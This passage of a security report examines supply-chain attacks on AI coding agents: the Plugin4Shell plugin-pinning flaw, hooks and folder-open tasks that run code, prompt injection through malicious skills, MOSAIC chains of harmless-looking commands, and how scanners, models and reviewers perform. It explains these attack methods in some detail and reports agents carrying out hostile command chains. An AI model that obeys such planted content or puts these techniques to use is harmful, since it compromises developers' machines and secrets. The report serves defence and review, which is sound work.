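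Most of the cleaned repositories belonged to organisations or maintainers who had help from security specialists. Those still infected on 11 June included a Nigerian bank's website and students' coursework. Taking a repository offline was quicker than cleaning it but could disrupt other people's projects. When GitHub disabled Microsoft's `functions-action`, other projects' automated releases that used it stopped working.

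### How registries and tool makers responded

GitHub, which also runs npm, changed several features the attackers had used. Since June 2026, jobs that handle outsiders' code can no longer alter the cache release jobs rely on, and GitHub's standard download step rejects such code by default in the riskiest cases. Together, these changes block the route into TanStack's release process.

npm added staged publishing in May. A maintainer who turns it on must approve each new version with a second login factor before anyone can install it. This supplies what the TanStack attestations lacked, evidence that a person intended the release, but it protects only projects that opt in.

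npm 12 followed on 8 July and no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the user allows them. Robert notes that the block also covers the automatic builds that Miasma exploited through `binding.gyp`. A rival program, pnpm, had stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default eighteen months earlier.

None of these changes would protect someone who downloads an infected repository and opens it in a coding agent, because that doesn't involve installing a package. The editor or agent has to provide that protection. In June, Visual Studio Code (2026) began letting users browse a new folder in restricted mode before deciding whether to trust it. OpenSourceMalware's advice to consider "workspace trust off by default" is easy to misread, because switching the feature off removes this protection. Users need new folders to start out untrusted.

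Attackers continued to use folder-open tasks after VS Code disabled them by default. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported on new npm and Go packages whose tasks ran code disguised as font files. The method may still work in old versions of VS Code and in other editors based on it.

Claude Code still has the gap described in the previous section. A developer who trusted mantine-datatable in May could have downloaded the June commit as a routine update, and the commit's hook would probably have run without a new prompt.

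## Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that was not checked

Miasma's hooks could arrive in a routine update of a trusted project. Plugin marketplaces try to prevent this by tying each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. In September 2026 the security company AIR (also known as Air Security) disclosed that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI never checked whether they had installed that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how someone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code for the reviewed version.

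### What a plugin brings with it

A plugin is a package that a user installs in one step to extend a coding agent. It can contain skills, hooks and MCP server settings, so one installation may supply both text for the model and commands for the host program. A plugin's session-start hook, like a project's, can run without a model.

Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox, with the user's full permissions. A skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

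*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, published Agent Plugins 1.0 on 6 August 2026 as a shared format for skills and MCP settings. According to Apache Magpie, this format has no place for hooks, so a plugin for Claude Code still needs a separate manifest (a file that describes the plugin's parts). Someone who opened only the shared manifest could miss a hook.

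### How a marketplace pins a plugin

A marketplace is a file that lists plugins and where to download each one, often from a Git repository. Git identifies every commit by a 40-character hash, which it computes from the commit's files and history.

Marketplace operators can review one commit of a plugin and pin the plugin to it by putting the commit's hash in the catalogue. Users should then receive that commit until the operators change the pin, even if the plugin's developer adds more commits. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the plugin's branches.

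Red Hat explains that without a pin, users get whatever is on the repository's default branch when they install the plugin. One malicious commit to that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

AIR had already shown that a trusted add-on can easily become malicious. In one project, its researchers built a malicious skill that spread to more than 26,000 agents. In another, SkillJacking, they reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. Pinning is the industry's main defense against changes made after a review.

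### Recording, fetching and verifying

A pin depends on three steps. The marketplace records the hash of the reviewed commit. The host program fetches that commit and places its files in the plugin's folder. It then verifies that the files there are from the recorded commit. All four agents left out the verification.

Claude Code, Codex and Copilot downloaded the plugin's repository and asked Git to open the recorded hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git lets people give a branch almost any name, including a commit's hash. If a branch and a commit both match the requested hash, Git opens the branch. Whoever controlled the repository could therefore create a branch named with the reviewed commit's hash, put different code on it and make it the repository's default. Git reported no error, and the host program treated the installation as a success.

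Gemini CLI had a different version of the problem. It downloaded the right commit, then tried to open it through `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's label for whatever it has just downloaded. If the default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git used the branch instead, and Gemini CLI installed the wrong files.

The table shows step by step how the version of the flaw in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot affects an invented plugin. `COMMIT-A` stands for the hash of the reviewed code and `COMMIT-B` for the hash of the attacker's code.

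| Step | With a working pin | With Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The catalogue contains `COMMIT-A` | The catalogue contains `COMMIT-A` |
| Fetch | Git opens the commit `COMMIT-A` | Git opens a branch named `COMMIT-A`, which contains `COMMIT-B` |
| Verify | The host program confirms that `COMMIT-A` is open | The host program doesn't check, and installs the files from `COMMIT-B` |

The marketplace had recorded the correct pinned version, but the fetch step retrieved a different one. Comparing the two would have caught the mismatch whatever its cause, so the lack of this one check left four products open to two different attacks.

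A correct check reads the hash of the checked-out commit from Git, compares it with the recorded hash and stops the installation if they differ. Constantin describes this as a one-line fix. The check has to compare hashes, not names, because the attacker's branch has the same name as the pin. Checking the plugin's version number doesn't help either, because the attacker can write any number in the manifest.

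A commit's hash depends on every file in the commit, so this comparison would also detect an edited hook script, which Codex's hook approval misses.

### What "zero-click" meant

AIR calls the flaw zero-click remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run code on a victim's machine without the victim doing anything when the malicious code arrived. The victim had to have installed the plugin beforehand.

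Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the unchecked step. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, sets out the order of events in AIR's scenario:

1. An attacker submits a harmless plugin. The marketplace reviews and pins it, and people install it.
2. The attacker releases a harmless update, and the marketplace changes the pin to the new commit.
3. The attacker creates a branch named after that commit and puts malicious code on it.
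4. Users' host programs update the plugin automatically and install the malicious code.

The second step limits the attacker somewhat. According to AIR's report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the swap reaches installed plugins when the marketplace changes the pin. An attacker therefore had to wait for the marketplace to accept an update.

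After the swap, a hook in the new files could run at the start of the next session. In Codex, the attacker could avoid the hook review by changing only the script that an approved hook calls.

AIR applies the zero-click label to all four products, but names only Claude Code and Codex as updating plugins automatically by default. Both had fixes before AIR published its findings and normally update themselves, so most of their users were probably safe from the zero-click attack by then. Copilot and Gemini CLI had no fix, but an attacker may have had to wait for users to install or update a plugin manually.

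### What an attacker had to control

The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, but not of the marketplace or the victim's machine. Digital Matters lists three ways this could happen: a plugin author turns malicious, an attacker steals a maintainer's account, or an attacker acquires the repository.

For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the repository also had to be on a service that allows branch names resembling hashes. GitHub rejects such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them.

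This condition makes AIR's headline, "millions of agents affected", easy to misread. Millions of people may have run a program with the flaw, but an attacker could reach only those with a plugin from a suitable host. If most plugins are on GitHub, which seems likely, far fewer people were exposed.

A marketplace could block the hash-named branches by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. AIR says this would not help with Gemini CLI, where the attacker's branch has a different kind of name. Sakis's claim that plugins on GitHub are protected is therefore correct for Copilot but not for Gemini CLI.

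### Fixes, dates and missing advisories

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, reported it to all four vendors in June and published its findings on 17 September. The table combines AIR's account with Digital Matters' checks of the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Product | Affected versions | Fix | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before 2.1.179 | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
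| Codex | Before 0.146.0 | 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | OpenAI mentioned the change in its changelog |
| GitHub Copilot | No safe version reported | None found by 27 September | GitHub said that its platform blocks such branch names |
| Gemini CLI | All versions | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the program |

AIR rates the flaw as high severity, but Digital Matters found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four vendors. The flaw therefore has no official score to compare with those of the earlier flaws, and organisations have to search for old copies of Claude Code or Codex by version. Sakis, citing The Register, wrote on 21 September that there were no known attacks.

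Anthropic's release notes gave users no reason to update quickly. The changes listed in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179* include repairs to mouse-wheel scrolling and a feedback survey, and Digital Matters found nothing about the pin in the full notes. OpenAI's changelog has a short entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". Anthropic had good reason to stay quiet in June, because a clear note could have alerted attackers while the other three products were still vulnerable. That reason mostly disappeared once AIR published the details.

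Anthropic and OpenAI had defended extending trust in a project to its later changes. But a pin exists to exclude later changes, and both companies fixed the missing check.

GitHub was less receptive. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's response that its platform prevents branches and tags from having names that look like commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Their argument is stronger, because GitHub's rule protects only repositories on GitHub and doesn't add the missing check to Copilot. For now, Copilot users can avoid the known attack by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub.

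Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security says doesn't have the pinning system the attack relies on. Moving would avoid the flaw, but people who want to stay on one version of a plugin would need another way to do so.

Updating the host program may not remove malicious files that an older version already installed. Anyone who used an affected version with plugins from outside GitHub would be wise to reinstall those plugins after updating, so that the new check applies.

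AIR has a commercial interest, since it sells companies a plugin marketplace and a filter. It says that customers using both were unaffected, but also that no marketplace can fully close the gap. Both statements can be true if the filter blocks the substituted code on the user's side, but buyers should ask how it does so.

### What a working pin cannot do

A pin that works gives users the same code that the marketplace reviewed. If the reviewer missed something malicious, every user gets that too. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites two surveys that suggest how often skills contain problems a reviewer could miss. The security company Snyk found at least one critical issue in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, less than 0.2%. Snyk's critical issues included exposed secrets as well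 as malware, which probably explains much of the difference.

A model is unreliable as a second check. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code.

A pin also fixes only what is in the commit, so it doesn't control an npm package with no fixed version, code that a script downloads, or a remote MCP server whose owner changes it. The security company SentinelOne warns that marketplace skills can teach an agent how to manage dependencies, with little transparency about where the code comes from. A skill's reviewed instructions could therefore send a model to a source that nobody reviewed.

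Anyone who can edit the marketplace's catalogue can replace the hash itself. The host program would then fetch and verify the new commit correctly, although nobody had reviewed it. Every change to a pin, even an apparently small update, therefore needs the same scrutiny as a new plugin.

Nor does a check during installation protect the files from malware that edits them afterwards.

Pinning also delays bug fixes, because a plugin with an accidental vulnerability stays vulnerable until the marketplace moves the pin. Frequent updates deliver fixes sooner but give reviewers more code to read. Turning off automatic plugin updates, which Sakis recommends for agents without a fix, lets users decide when new code arrives but can leave old bugs in place longer.

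## Reviewing a file before loading it

Pinning a version protects users only if somebody has properly reviewed that version. The procedure below is for anyone loading an exported agent, a character card, a plugin or a project with agent settings from a source they don't fully trust. Each step responds to a flaw or attack described above, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

### The procedure

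1. Open the file as text, outside the agent. Starting an agent in the folder may already run code, and so may opening the folder in an editor that runs tasks. A plain text viewer or the repository's web page is safer. Use a viewer that marks invisible characters, because OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that some of them can mislead reviewers.

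2. Record where the file came from and its exact version. For a repository, write down the full commit hash. For a single file, compute a hash of the download. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the file that runs is the one somebody reviewed. A familiar author's name proves little, since Miasma put real maintainers' names on its commits.

3. List the triggers, because they determine what runs before a model or a person can intervene. Include hooks, load events, folder-open tasks and local MCP servers. The reviewer has to know which files the host program reads. For Claude Code, the University of Maryland course page lists `CLAUDE.md`, `.mcp.json`, and the settings files and subfolders in `.claude`.

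4. Read all the code and follow every reference to another file, since a trigger may only call a separate script. If the code downloads more code when it runs, get the exact version of that too, or reject the file.

5. List every command, environment value and network address. A harmless program can become dangerous if a setting changes what it loads or where it sends data. One of the settings files that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found pointing to a proxy also turned off usage reports, error reports and cost warnings, so users had fewer chances to notice.

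6. Compare the requested tools with those the task needs. An unnecessary tool gives a prompt injection more to work with. Check how broad each permission is, too. Kapner and colleagues give the example of `Bash(python:*)`, which doesn't restrict which Python program the model may run.

7. Look for settings that grant approvals, such as preapproved servers or tools, because they can remove a later prompt. A missing setting can have the same effect, as with Letta tools that run without approval by default.

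8. Load the file first in a disposable environment without credentials, such as a temporary virtual machine, and watch which programs start and which addresses they contact. Reading can miss things, but code can't steal a password that isn't there. If the agent needs a model key, use a temporary one with a low spending limit.

9. Review the file again after any change, including changes to the scripts and packages it uses. The host program may not ask for a new approval, so compare the new version with the recorded one.

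In step 8, copying the files into the environment is safer than sharing the original folder with it. Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide to its sandboxes for agents, warns that changes in a shared folder appear immediately on the user's own machine. These changes can include new Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at events such as a commit. `git diff`, the usual command for showing changes, doesn't list new hooks.

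A reviewer can usually work out what a short script will do by reading it, but can only judge how risky an instruction looks. Barclay (2026) argues in *Your Agent's Hidden Supply Chain* that nobody can reliably predict what an instruction will make an agent do, because the agent combines it with whatever memory, tools and earlier conversations it finds on the machine.

### The example file, line by line

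Suppose a stranger shares the invented `garden-diary` file from the first section. The reviewer opens it in a text viewer, records a hash of the download, and reads every line.

| Line | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `name: garden-diary` | A label, which doesn't prove who wrote the file | Keep |
| `instructions: "Help the user…"` | One sentence that fits the task, with no hidden characters | Keep |
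| `on_load: greet` | Runs code before the user can act, which a diary doesn't need | Delete |
| `code:` | Contains one block, used only by `on_load` | Delete |
| `greet:` | The name of that block | Delete |
| `scope: system` | Gives a greeting the user's full rights | Delete |
| `body: print(…)` | Prints a greeting and refers to no other file or address | Delete, though harmless |
| `tools:` | Lists two tools | Keep |
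| `read_diary: {}` | The task needs this tool, but the file doesn't contain its code or say whether it is on | Check what the host program's tool does, then turn it on explicitly |
| `send_email:` | The task doesn't need this tool | Keep the entry so that the tool stays off |
| `enabled: false` | Turns `send_email` off | Keep |
| `change_needs: owner` | Lets only the owner turn it on | Keep, after checking that the owner is the user and not the file's author |
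| `locks:` | Contains one lock | Keep |
| `instructions: sha256-EXAMPLE` | A placeholder that matches no text | Replace with a hash of the reviewed instructions |

The reviewer deletes the harmless greeting because a later update could replace its code by changing only `body`, which would be easier to miss than a new trigger.

Deleting the `send_email` entry could make the file less safe. If the host program has its own tool of that name, deleting the entry would also remove the instruction to keep that tool off, and the program's default would apply.

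The file contains no environment values, network addresses or preapprovals, so steps 5 and 7 add nothing. The reviewer rejects the original and prepares this version for a trial:

```yaml
name: garden-diary
instructions: "Help the user keep a gardening diary."
tools:
  read_diary:
    enabled: true
  send_email:
    enabled: false
    change_needs: owner
locks:
  instructions: sha256-REVIEWED
```

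This version should not start any program when it loads. If one starts, the reviewer has misunderstood either the file or the host program and should stop the trial.

### What Datadog's search terms find

Datadog Security Labs published a text search that helps with steps 3 to 5. It searches `.mcp.json`, VS Code workspace files and the folders `.claude`, `.codex`, `.vscode` and `.devcontainer`. The `.devcontainer` folder describes a development container, a ready-made environment for working on a project.

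| Search terms | What a match may show |
|---|---|
| `hooks`, `runOn`, `folderOpen` | An event that starts a command |
| `mcpServers`, `mcp_servers` | A list of MCP servers |
| `command`, `args`, `cwd` | A program, its arguments and its working folder |
| `env`, `env_vars`, `envFile` | Environment values, or a file that contains them |
| `PATH`, `BASH_ENV`, `NODE_OPTIONS`, `PYTHONPATH`, `sitecustomize` | A change to which program runs or what it loads |
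| `LD_PRELOAD`, names starting with `DYLD_` | Extra code for Linux or macOS to load into programs |
| `initializeCommand`, `postCreateCommand`, `postStartCommand` | A command that runs while a development container is being set up or started |

Datadog warns that the search can miss a reference to another file, an ordinary-looking program in a folder on `PATH`, or a startup method specific to one programming language. The search also covers only two of the five files that Miasma changed in mantine-datatable, those for Claude Code and VS Code. It doesn't check `.gemini`, `.cursor` or `package.json`.

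The search terms don't include approval settings such as `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, so the search doesn't help with step 7. It also shows only matching lines. If a settings file redirects Claude Code's model requests, the search may show the line where the `env` block begins but not the line with the new address. A reviewer should therefore open every file with a match.

A reviewer also needs different search terms for each file format. None of Datadog's search terms would match anything in `garden-diary`, although that file runs code when it is loaded. For a .af file, the reviewer would search for `source_code` instead.

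### Harmless settings that combine

A reviewer who checks entries one at a time can miss an attack that depends on two of them. *MOSAIC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies commands that look normal separately but cause harm together, because one changes a setting or file that another later uses.

In the main example, a project's README includes a routine setup step that configures Git to run hooks from a folder in the repository. When the agent later commits its work, Git runs a hostile script from that folder. Developers often run both commands, so neither looks suspicious.

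The researchers collected 30,180 records from vulnerability databases and security blogs and narrowed them to 454 that documented useful command behaviour. A language model helped combine these behaviours into 101 attack chains of two to four steps. For each chain, the researchers built a test project and wrote an ordinary request, such as setting the project up. They ran every chain on five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with five models each, for 2,525 trials. A trial succeeded only if the agent ran the linked commands and a marker, such as a new file, confirmed the final effect.

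The attacks succeeded in 2,439 trials (96.59%), with rates of 99.05% for two-step chains and 95.20% for four-step chains. Most failures occurred because the agent happened to complete the task another way, not because it detected the danger. When the researchers wrote the same goals as explicit malicious instructions, two methods succeeded in only 11 and 4 of 505 trials on Claude Code.

They also tested five defences on Claude Code, where 488 of 505 attacks had succeeded with no defence. Three of the defences made no difference. Semgrep, which scanned the attacker's files and each command, reduced the successes to 438. AlignmentCheck, which compared the agent's actions with the user's request, reduced them to 417.

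The 96.59% figure comes from 101 chains that the researchers had already confirmed worked when run directly, so it doesn't estimate how often a typical hostile project would succeed. The researchers also used smaller or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and stronger models might notice more of the attacks. These attacks needed a model to run the commands, but settings can also combine to cause harm without one. In Datadog's Claude Code test, a changed `PATH` was dangerous only because the project also contained a program called `git`.

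Wu and colleagues didn't test human reviewers. In the Git example, someone who followed the setting to the hooks folder and read the script would have found the attack. For each value in step 5, a reviewer should therefore ask which program will use it later and what that program will run.

### How accurate scanners, models and people are

Hooks, MCP server entries and .af files can act without a model, but no published study appears to report how often reviewers, scanners or models catch malicious ones. Kapner and colleagues scanned hooks and server settings but didn't measure how many problems their scan missed. Most available error rates are for skills.

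*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,740 skills from public collections. Its hardest test used 839 malicious and 545 benign skills from collections left out of its classifier's training data.

| Study | Detector | Malicious skills found | Benign skills flagged |
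|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner, any alert | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 of 80 (85%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system, with a sandbox trial | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Their own classifier, based on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |
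| Wang and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner, serious alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |

Cisco's scanner found 91% of malicious skills in one study and 2.5% in the other. The studies used different samples, and they also used the scanner differently. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, while Wang and colleagues counted only high and critical alerts and scanned each skill's main instruction file without its scripts. A scanner's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its settings and which files it scanned.

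The results support a trial run in a sandbox. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave their system only the text of each skill, it found 54 of the 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. With sandbox records added, it found 63 and wrongly flagged 5. The system still missed 12 malicious skills when it also used rule-based scanning, so a trial run that reveals nothing suspicious doesn't prove that a file is safe. The sample was also small, and some of the skills labelled benign had not been independently checked.

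Scanners in public registries often disagree. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on ClawHub, a registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two people with security experience then judged 180 cases without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners caught an estimated 22%, 25% and 61% of the skills the reviewers would have flagged. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. A flag meant that a skill deserved a closer look, so these figures don't show how much malware the scanners missed.

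Waiting until every scanner flags a file would not work either. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills, and all five flagged the same skill in only 33 cases.

*MalTool* (2026) tested detectors on the code of individual tools, the closest match to what a .af file contains. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal missed nearly all the malicious samples, and other detectors raised false alarms. Two of the researchers checked 200 supposedly benign tools that a combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

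VirusTotal's Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that the service's AI analysis flagged a malicious `tasks.json` that ordinary security engines missed for several days. They promote the product in the article but give no error rate.

There is less evidence about human reviewers. One member of Kapner's team reviewed 743 findings and agreed with the study's labels on 93.3% of them. On the 157 disputed cases that a language model had decided, agreement fell to 70.7%, only modestly better than chance. Agreement also doesn't show that a finding is correct. The team had to remove 62 findings that two of its own programs had both reported, because both programs treated certain permissions for the `find` command as permission to run any program, which Claude Code specifically prevents.

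Malicious files are also rare in most collections, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched the READMEs of two million popular repositories for hidden text aimed at AI and confirmed attacks in four. Across the study's datasets, only 32 of the 1,019 items labeled as attacks kept that label after manual review. The reviewers also found 11 attacks among items with other labels.

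Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills, of which 10 are malicious, with a detector as accurate as Truong-Le's system. It would flag eight or nine of the malicious skills and about 830 benign ones, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real. Scanners can help a reviewer decide which skills to read first, but a clean result is a poor reason to leave a skill unread, because the detector would still miss one or two of the malicious ones.

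### Reviewing as a team

A team can divide this work through its code host, such as GitHub, where a `CODEOWNERS` file assigns people to particular files. Enforcing those assignments requires a branch rule. A sample rule published by twodragon0 requires two approvals and a code owner's review, and it cancels earlier approvals when someone adds new commits. Without that last condition, an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add a hook before the merge.

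OWASP recommends treating agents' rules files as critical to security, and lists `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and the `.claude` folder among them. Its list leaves out several files and folders that can start a program, so a team should add `.mcp.json`, `.codex`, `.gemini`, `.vscode` and `.devcontainer`. The scripts these files call also need code owners, as does `CODEOWNERS` itself. The review rule should also block direct commits, because Miasma used stolen tokens to make them without proposing changes for review.

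An automated check can then block a merge until an owner has reviewed any new or changed trigger. MintMCP, a vendor of MCP software, suggests flagging session-start hooks, changes to `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` and the setting that approves all of a project's servers. OWASP also suggests flagging invisible characters. The check should read the files as text without starting an agent or running the project's code. It should use rules from the main branch so that a proposed change can't rewrite them.

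Some teams also have an AI agent review each change. OWASP warns that text in a hostile change could trick the agent into leaking the organisation's secrets, and advises against accepting its approval in place of a person's. Teams that use an AI reviewer should run it without access to those secrets.

These controls cover only the team's own repositories. For outside projects, a shared list of reviewed commits would save colleagues from repeating reviews. Apache Magpie also specifies exact versions of its sandboxing programs on Linux, but always installs the latest Claude Code to get security fixes. This exception is sensible because old versions have many of the flaws described above.

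### When time is short

The disposable environment matters most, because it limits the damage even when the reviewer misses something. A reviewer with only a few minutes should load the file there and nowhere else. Recording the version takes seconds and lets the reviewer finish the review later.

The reviewer should next check the triggers, the code they run and any settings that grant approvals. Carefully comparing the tools can wait while the agent has no credentials or private data to misuse, but the reviewer should finish it before moving the file to an everyday machine.

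If a trigger has no clear purpose or runs more code than anyone has time to read, the quickest safe decision is to reject the file. In mantine-datatable, the title of Miasma's commit didn't match its changes, which was reason enough to reject it, even for a reviewer who couldn't understand the script.

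## Restricted-tool flags and lock fields

Reviews can miss hidden instructions, even when a model helps. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute planted instructions in a copy of geopy, a library for looking up map coordinates. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained any hidden instructions, both answered no.

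Restricted-tool flags and lock fields limit the damage when a review fails. They matter most when a file omits an entry, because the host program then applies a default. If that default leaves tools on, omitting the entry has the same effect as allowing them.

### What a missing entry means

Under allow-by-default, an agent gets every tool except those someone has turned off, while under deny-by-default it gets only those someone has turned on. Both can give the agent the same tools when someone writes the file, but if the host program later gains a new tool, the agent gets it automatically only under allow-by-default.

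Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, supports both approaches in one format. Kiro's *Agent config changes* describes a `tools` field that holds either a list or `"*"`, which means every available tool. The `excludedTools` field removes tools even if `tools` includes them. The last column below covers a hypothetical update that adds a tool called `deploy`.

| `tools` | `excludedTools` | What the agent gets | After the update |
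|---|---|---|---|
| `["read", "knowledge"]` | Empty | The reading tools and `knowledge` | No change |
| `["read", "knowledge"]` | `["knowledge"]` | The reading tools | No change |
| `"*"` | `["knowledge"]` | Everything except `knowledge` | `deploy` as well |

Kiro suggests the combination in the last row for people who want to block a few specific tools. This is convenient, but a list of blocked tools is bound to be incomplete, like a list of forbidden environment variables. A list of permitted tools is safer, but what it permits can still change, because `read` is a category and an update could add a tool to it.

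Version 3 of Kiro's command-line program also separates which tools an agent has from what it may do with them. For example, an agent might have the shell tool but need a person's approval for any command other than `npm`. The older format used lists of allowed and denied commands with a `denyByDefault` field, which Kiro sets to `false` in its example. Version 3 skips old files that rely on those fields until the user converts them. This is inconvenient, but guessing what an old rule meant could give an agent more access than the rule's author intended.

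Pimcore, a platform for managing product data, is closer to deny-by-default. According to its *Tool Security Reference*, every agent can read and search files within its own session's folders. Creating files, editing them and fetching web pages are off until the agent's configuration lists those tools. The configuration cannot turn on shell commands or the tool that starts sub-agents, which is blocked because a sub-agent could get around the restrictions. Listing `create` or `edit` turns on the tool and also approves write permission, so the same line removes the prompt.

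For some flags, `false` is the less strict setting. In Alirion's *Agent Definition Specification*, a format for business agents, `allow_external_http` and `require_human_approval` both default to `false`. If an author leaves out both, the agent's tools can't contact outside web addresses but can run without a person's approval, as Letta's tools do by default.

### Who controls the flag

A flag in an untrusted file records what the file's author wants. It protects the user only if the host program enforces it and the file can't loosen the program's own limits.

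Besides listing tools, Kiro's agent files can contain permission rules with the effect `allow`, such as one that lets the agent run any `npm` command without asking. An attacker who wants to remove that prompt might add the same rule a colleague might add to save time. Claude Code had a similar problem when a project could approve its own MCP servers.

Alirion's format handles this better. The organisation keeps a registry of tools with limits on each, and an agent file can only make those limits tighter. In the specification's example, the registry allows an agent to send three emails per run without approval, and the agent's file reduces this to one email with approval. If a file removes an approval that the registry requires, validation fails. The runtime accepts only files that a compiler has checked and converted, so the rejected file never runs. An error is also more useful than quietly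 ignoring the line, because the reviewer can see that somebody tried to loosen a limit.

### Combining a file's list with the host's policy

A host program can apply the same principle to a whole list of tools with one rule:

```text
effective tools = (requested ∩ allowed) − denied
```

The requested tools are the ones the file lists, and the allowed tools are the ones the host's policy permits. The intersection (∩) contains only tools in both lists, and the minus sign then removes any denied tools.

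Suppose a stranger's diary agent lists `read_diary`, `send_email` and `run_command`. The host's policy allows `read_diary`, `write_diary` and `send_email`, but the user has denied `send_email`.

| Tool | Requested by the file | Allowed by the policy | Denied | Correct result | If the host adds the lists together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_diary` | Yes | Yes | No | On | On |
| `write_diary` | No | Yes | No | Off | On |
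| `send_email` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Off | Off |
| `run_command` | Yes | No | No | Off | **On** |

Under the correct rule, the stranger could request every tool and still get nothing outside the policy, so the agent could have at most `read_diary` and `write_diary`. The file can safely include its own denials, because a denial can only remove tools.

The last column shows what happens if the host program uses `(requested ∪ allowed) − denied`, where ∪ combines both lists. The agent gains `run_command` simply because the stranger requested it. `send_email` stays off only because the user denied it by name, so the policy would have to list every dangerous tool in advance.

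This is an easy mistake to make, because programs often combine settings from several files by joining their lists. Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges permission rules from different levels, while for most other settings the higher level overrides the lower one. Merging is harmless for denials, but it lets a lower level add permissions. To prevent this, an organisation has to turn on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's permission rules. The equivalent lock for MCP servers follows the set rule closely, because Claude Code takes the allowed servers only from the organisation and the denied ones from every level.

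Many host programs can also ask a person, a third setting between on and off. The natural extension is for the strictest setting to win, so "deny" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". Codex does this for commands. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, an organisation's command rules may only be `prompt` or `forbidden`, and the most restrictive rule wins if they conflict with the user's.

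The set rule also assumes that a name means the same thing in every list. If a stranger's file can supply its own tool called `read_diary`, comparing names will let it through. Codex therefore enables an MCP server only if its name and its identity (a command or web address) both match an entry in the organisation's list. This avoids Cursor's old mistake of checking only the name, but an entry that approves the command `npx` may still approve any package that `npx` can download. The sample policy for Copilot in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* is narrower because it includes the package name, but it asks for the latest version instead of a fixed one.

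### VS Code's Restricted Mode and protected settings

Restricted Mode applies deny-by-default to a whole folder. It blocks agents, tasks, debugging and the terminal, where a shell can run startup code from the folder. It also ignores workspace settings (those stored in the project) that could do harm, such as one that specifies which program checks the code.

VS Code disables extensions in an untrusted folder unless their developers have declared them safe to use there. A developer can also declare limited support and list the settings that require trust. The built-in PHP extension uses this to ignore a project's choice of PHP program until the user trusts the folder.

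The protection has gaps. VS Code warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode. Users can override an extension's declaration or turn the feature off for a session with a command-line option. VS Code also trusts some environments automatically, including a Docker container the user connects to. Someone who follows the earlier advice to test a file in a disposable container may therefore get no Restricted Mode there, and has to rely on the container having nothing worth stealing.

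Some limits remain after the user trusts a folder. Microsoft's *User and workspace settings* states that a workspace can't override application-wide settings for updates and security. A company can also set policy values, which override both user and workspace settings, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*.

According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, administrators can turn off the setting that approves every tool call in every workspace, so that nobody can turn it on again. The same policy is weaker in Copilot's command-line program, where it blocks the options that allow everything at once but not narrower ones such as `--allow-all-tools`, which still seems broad enough to be a concern.

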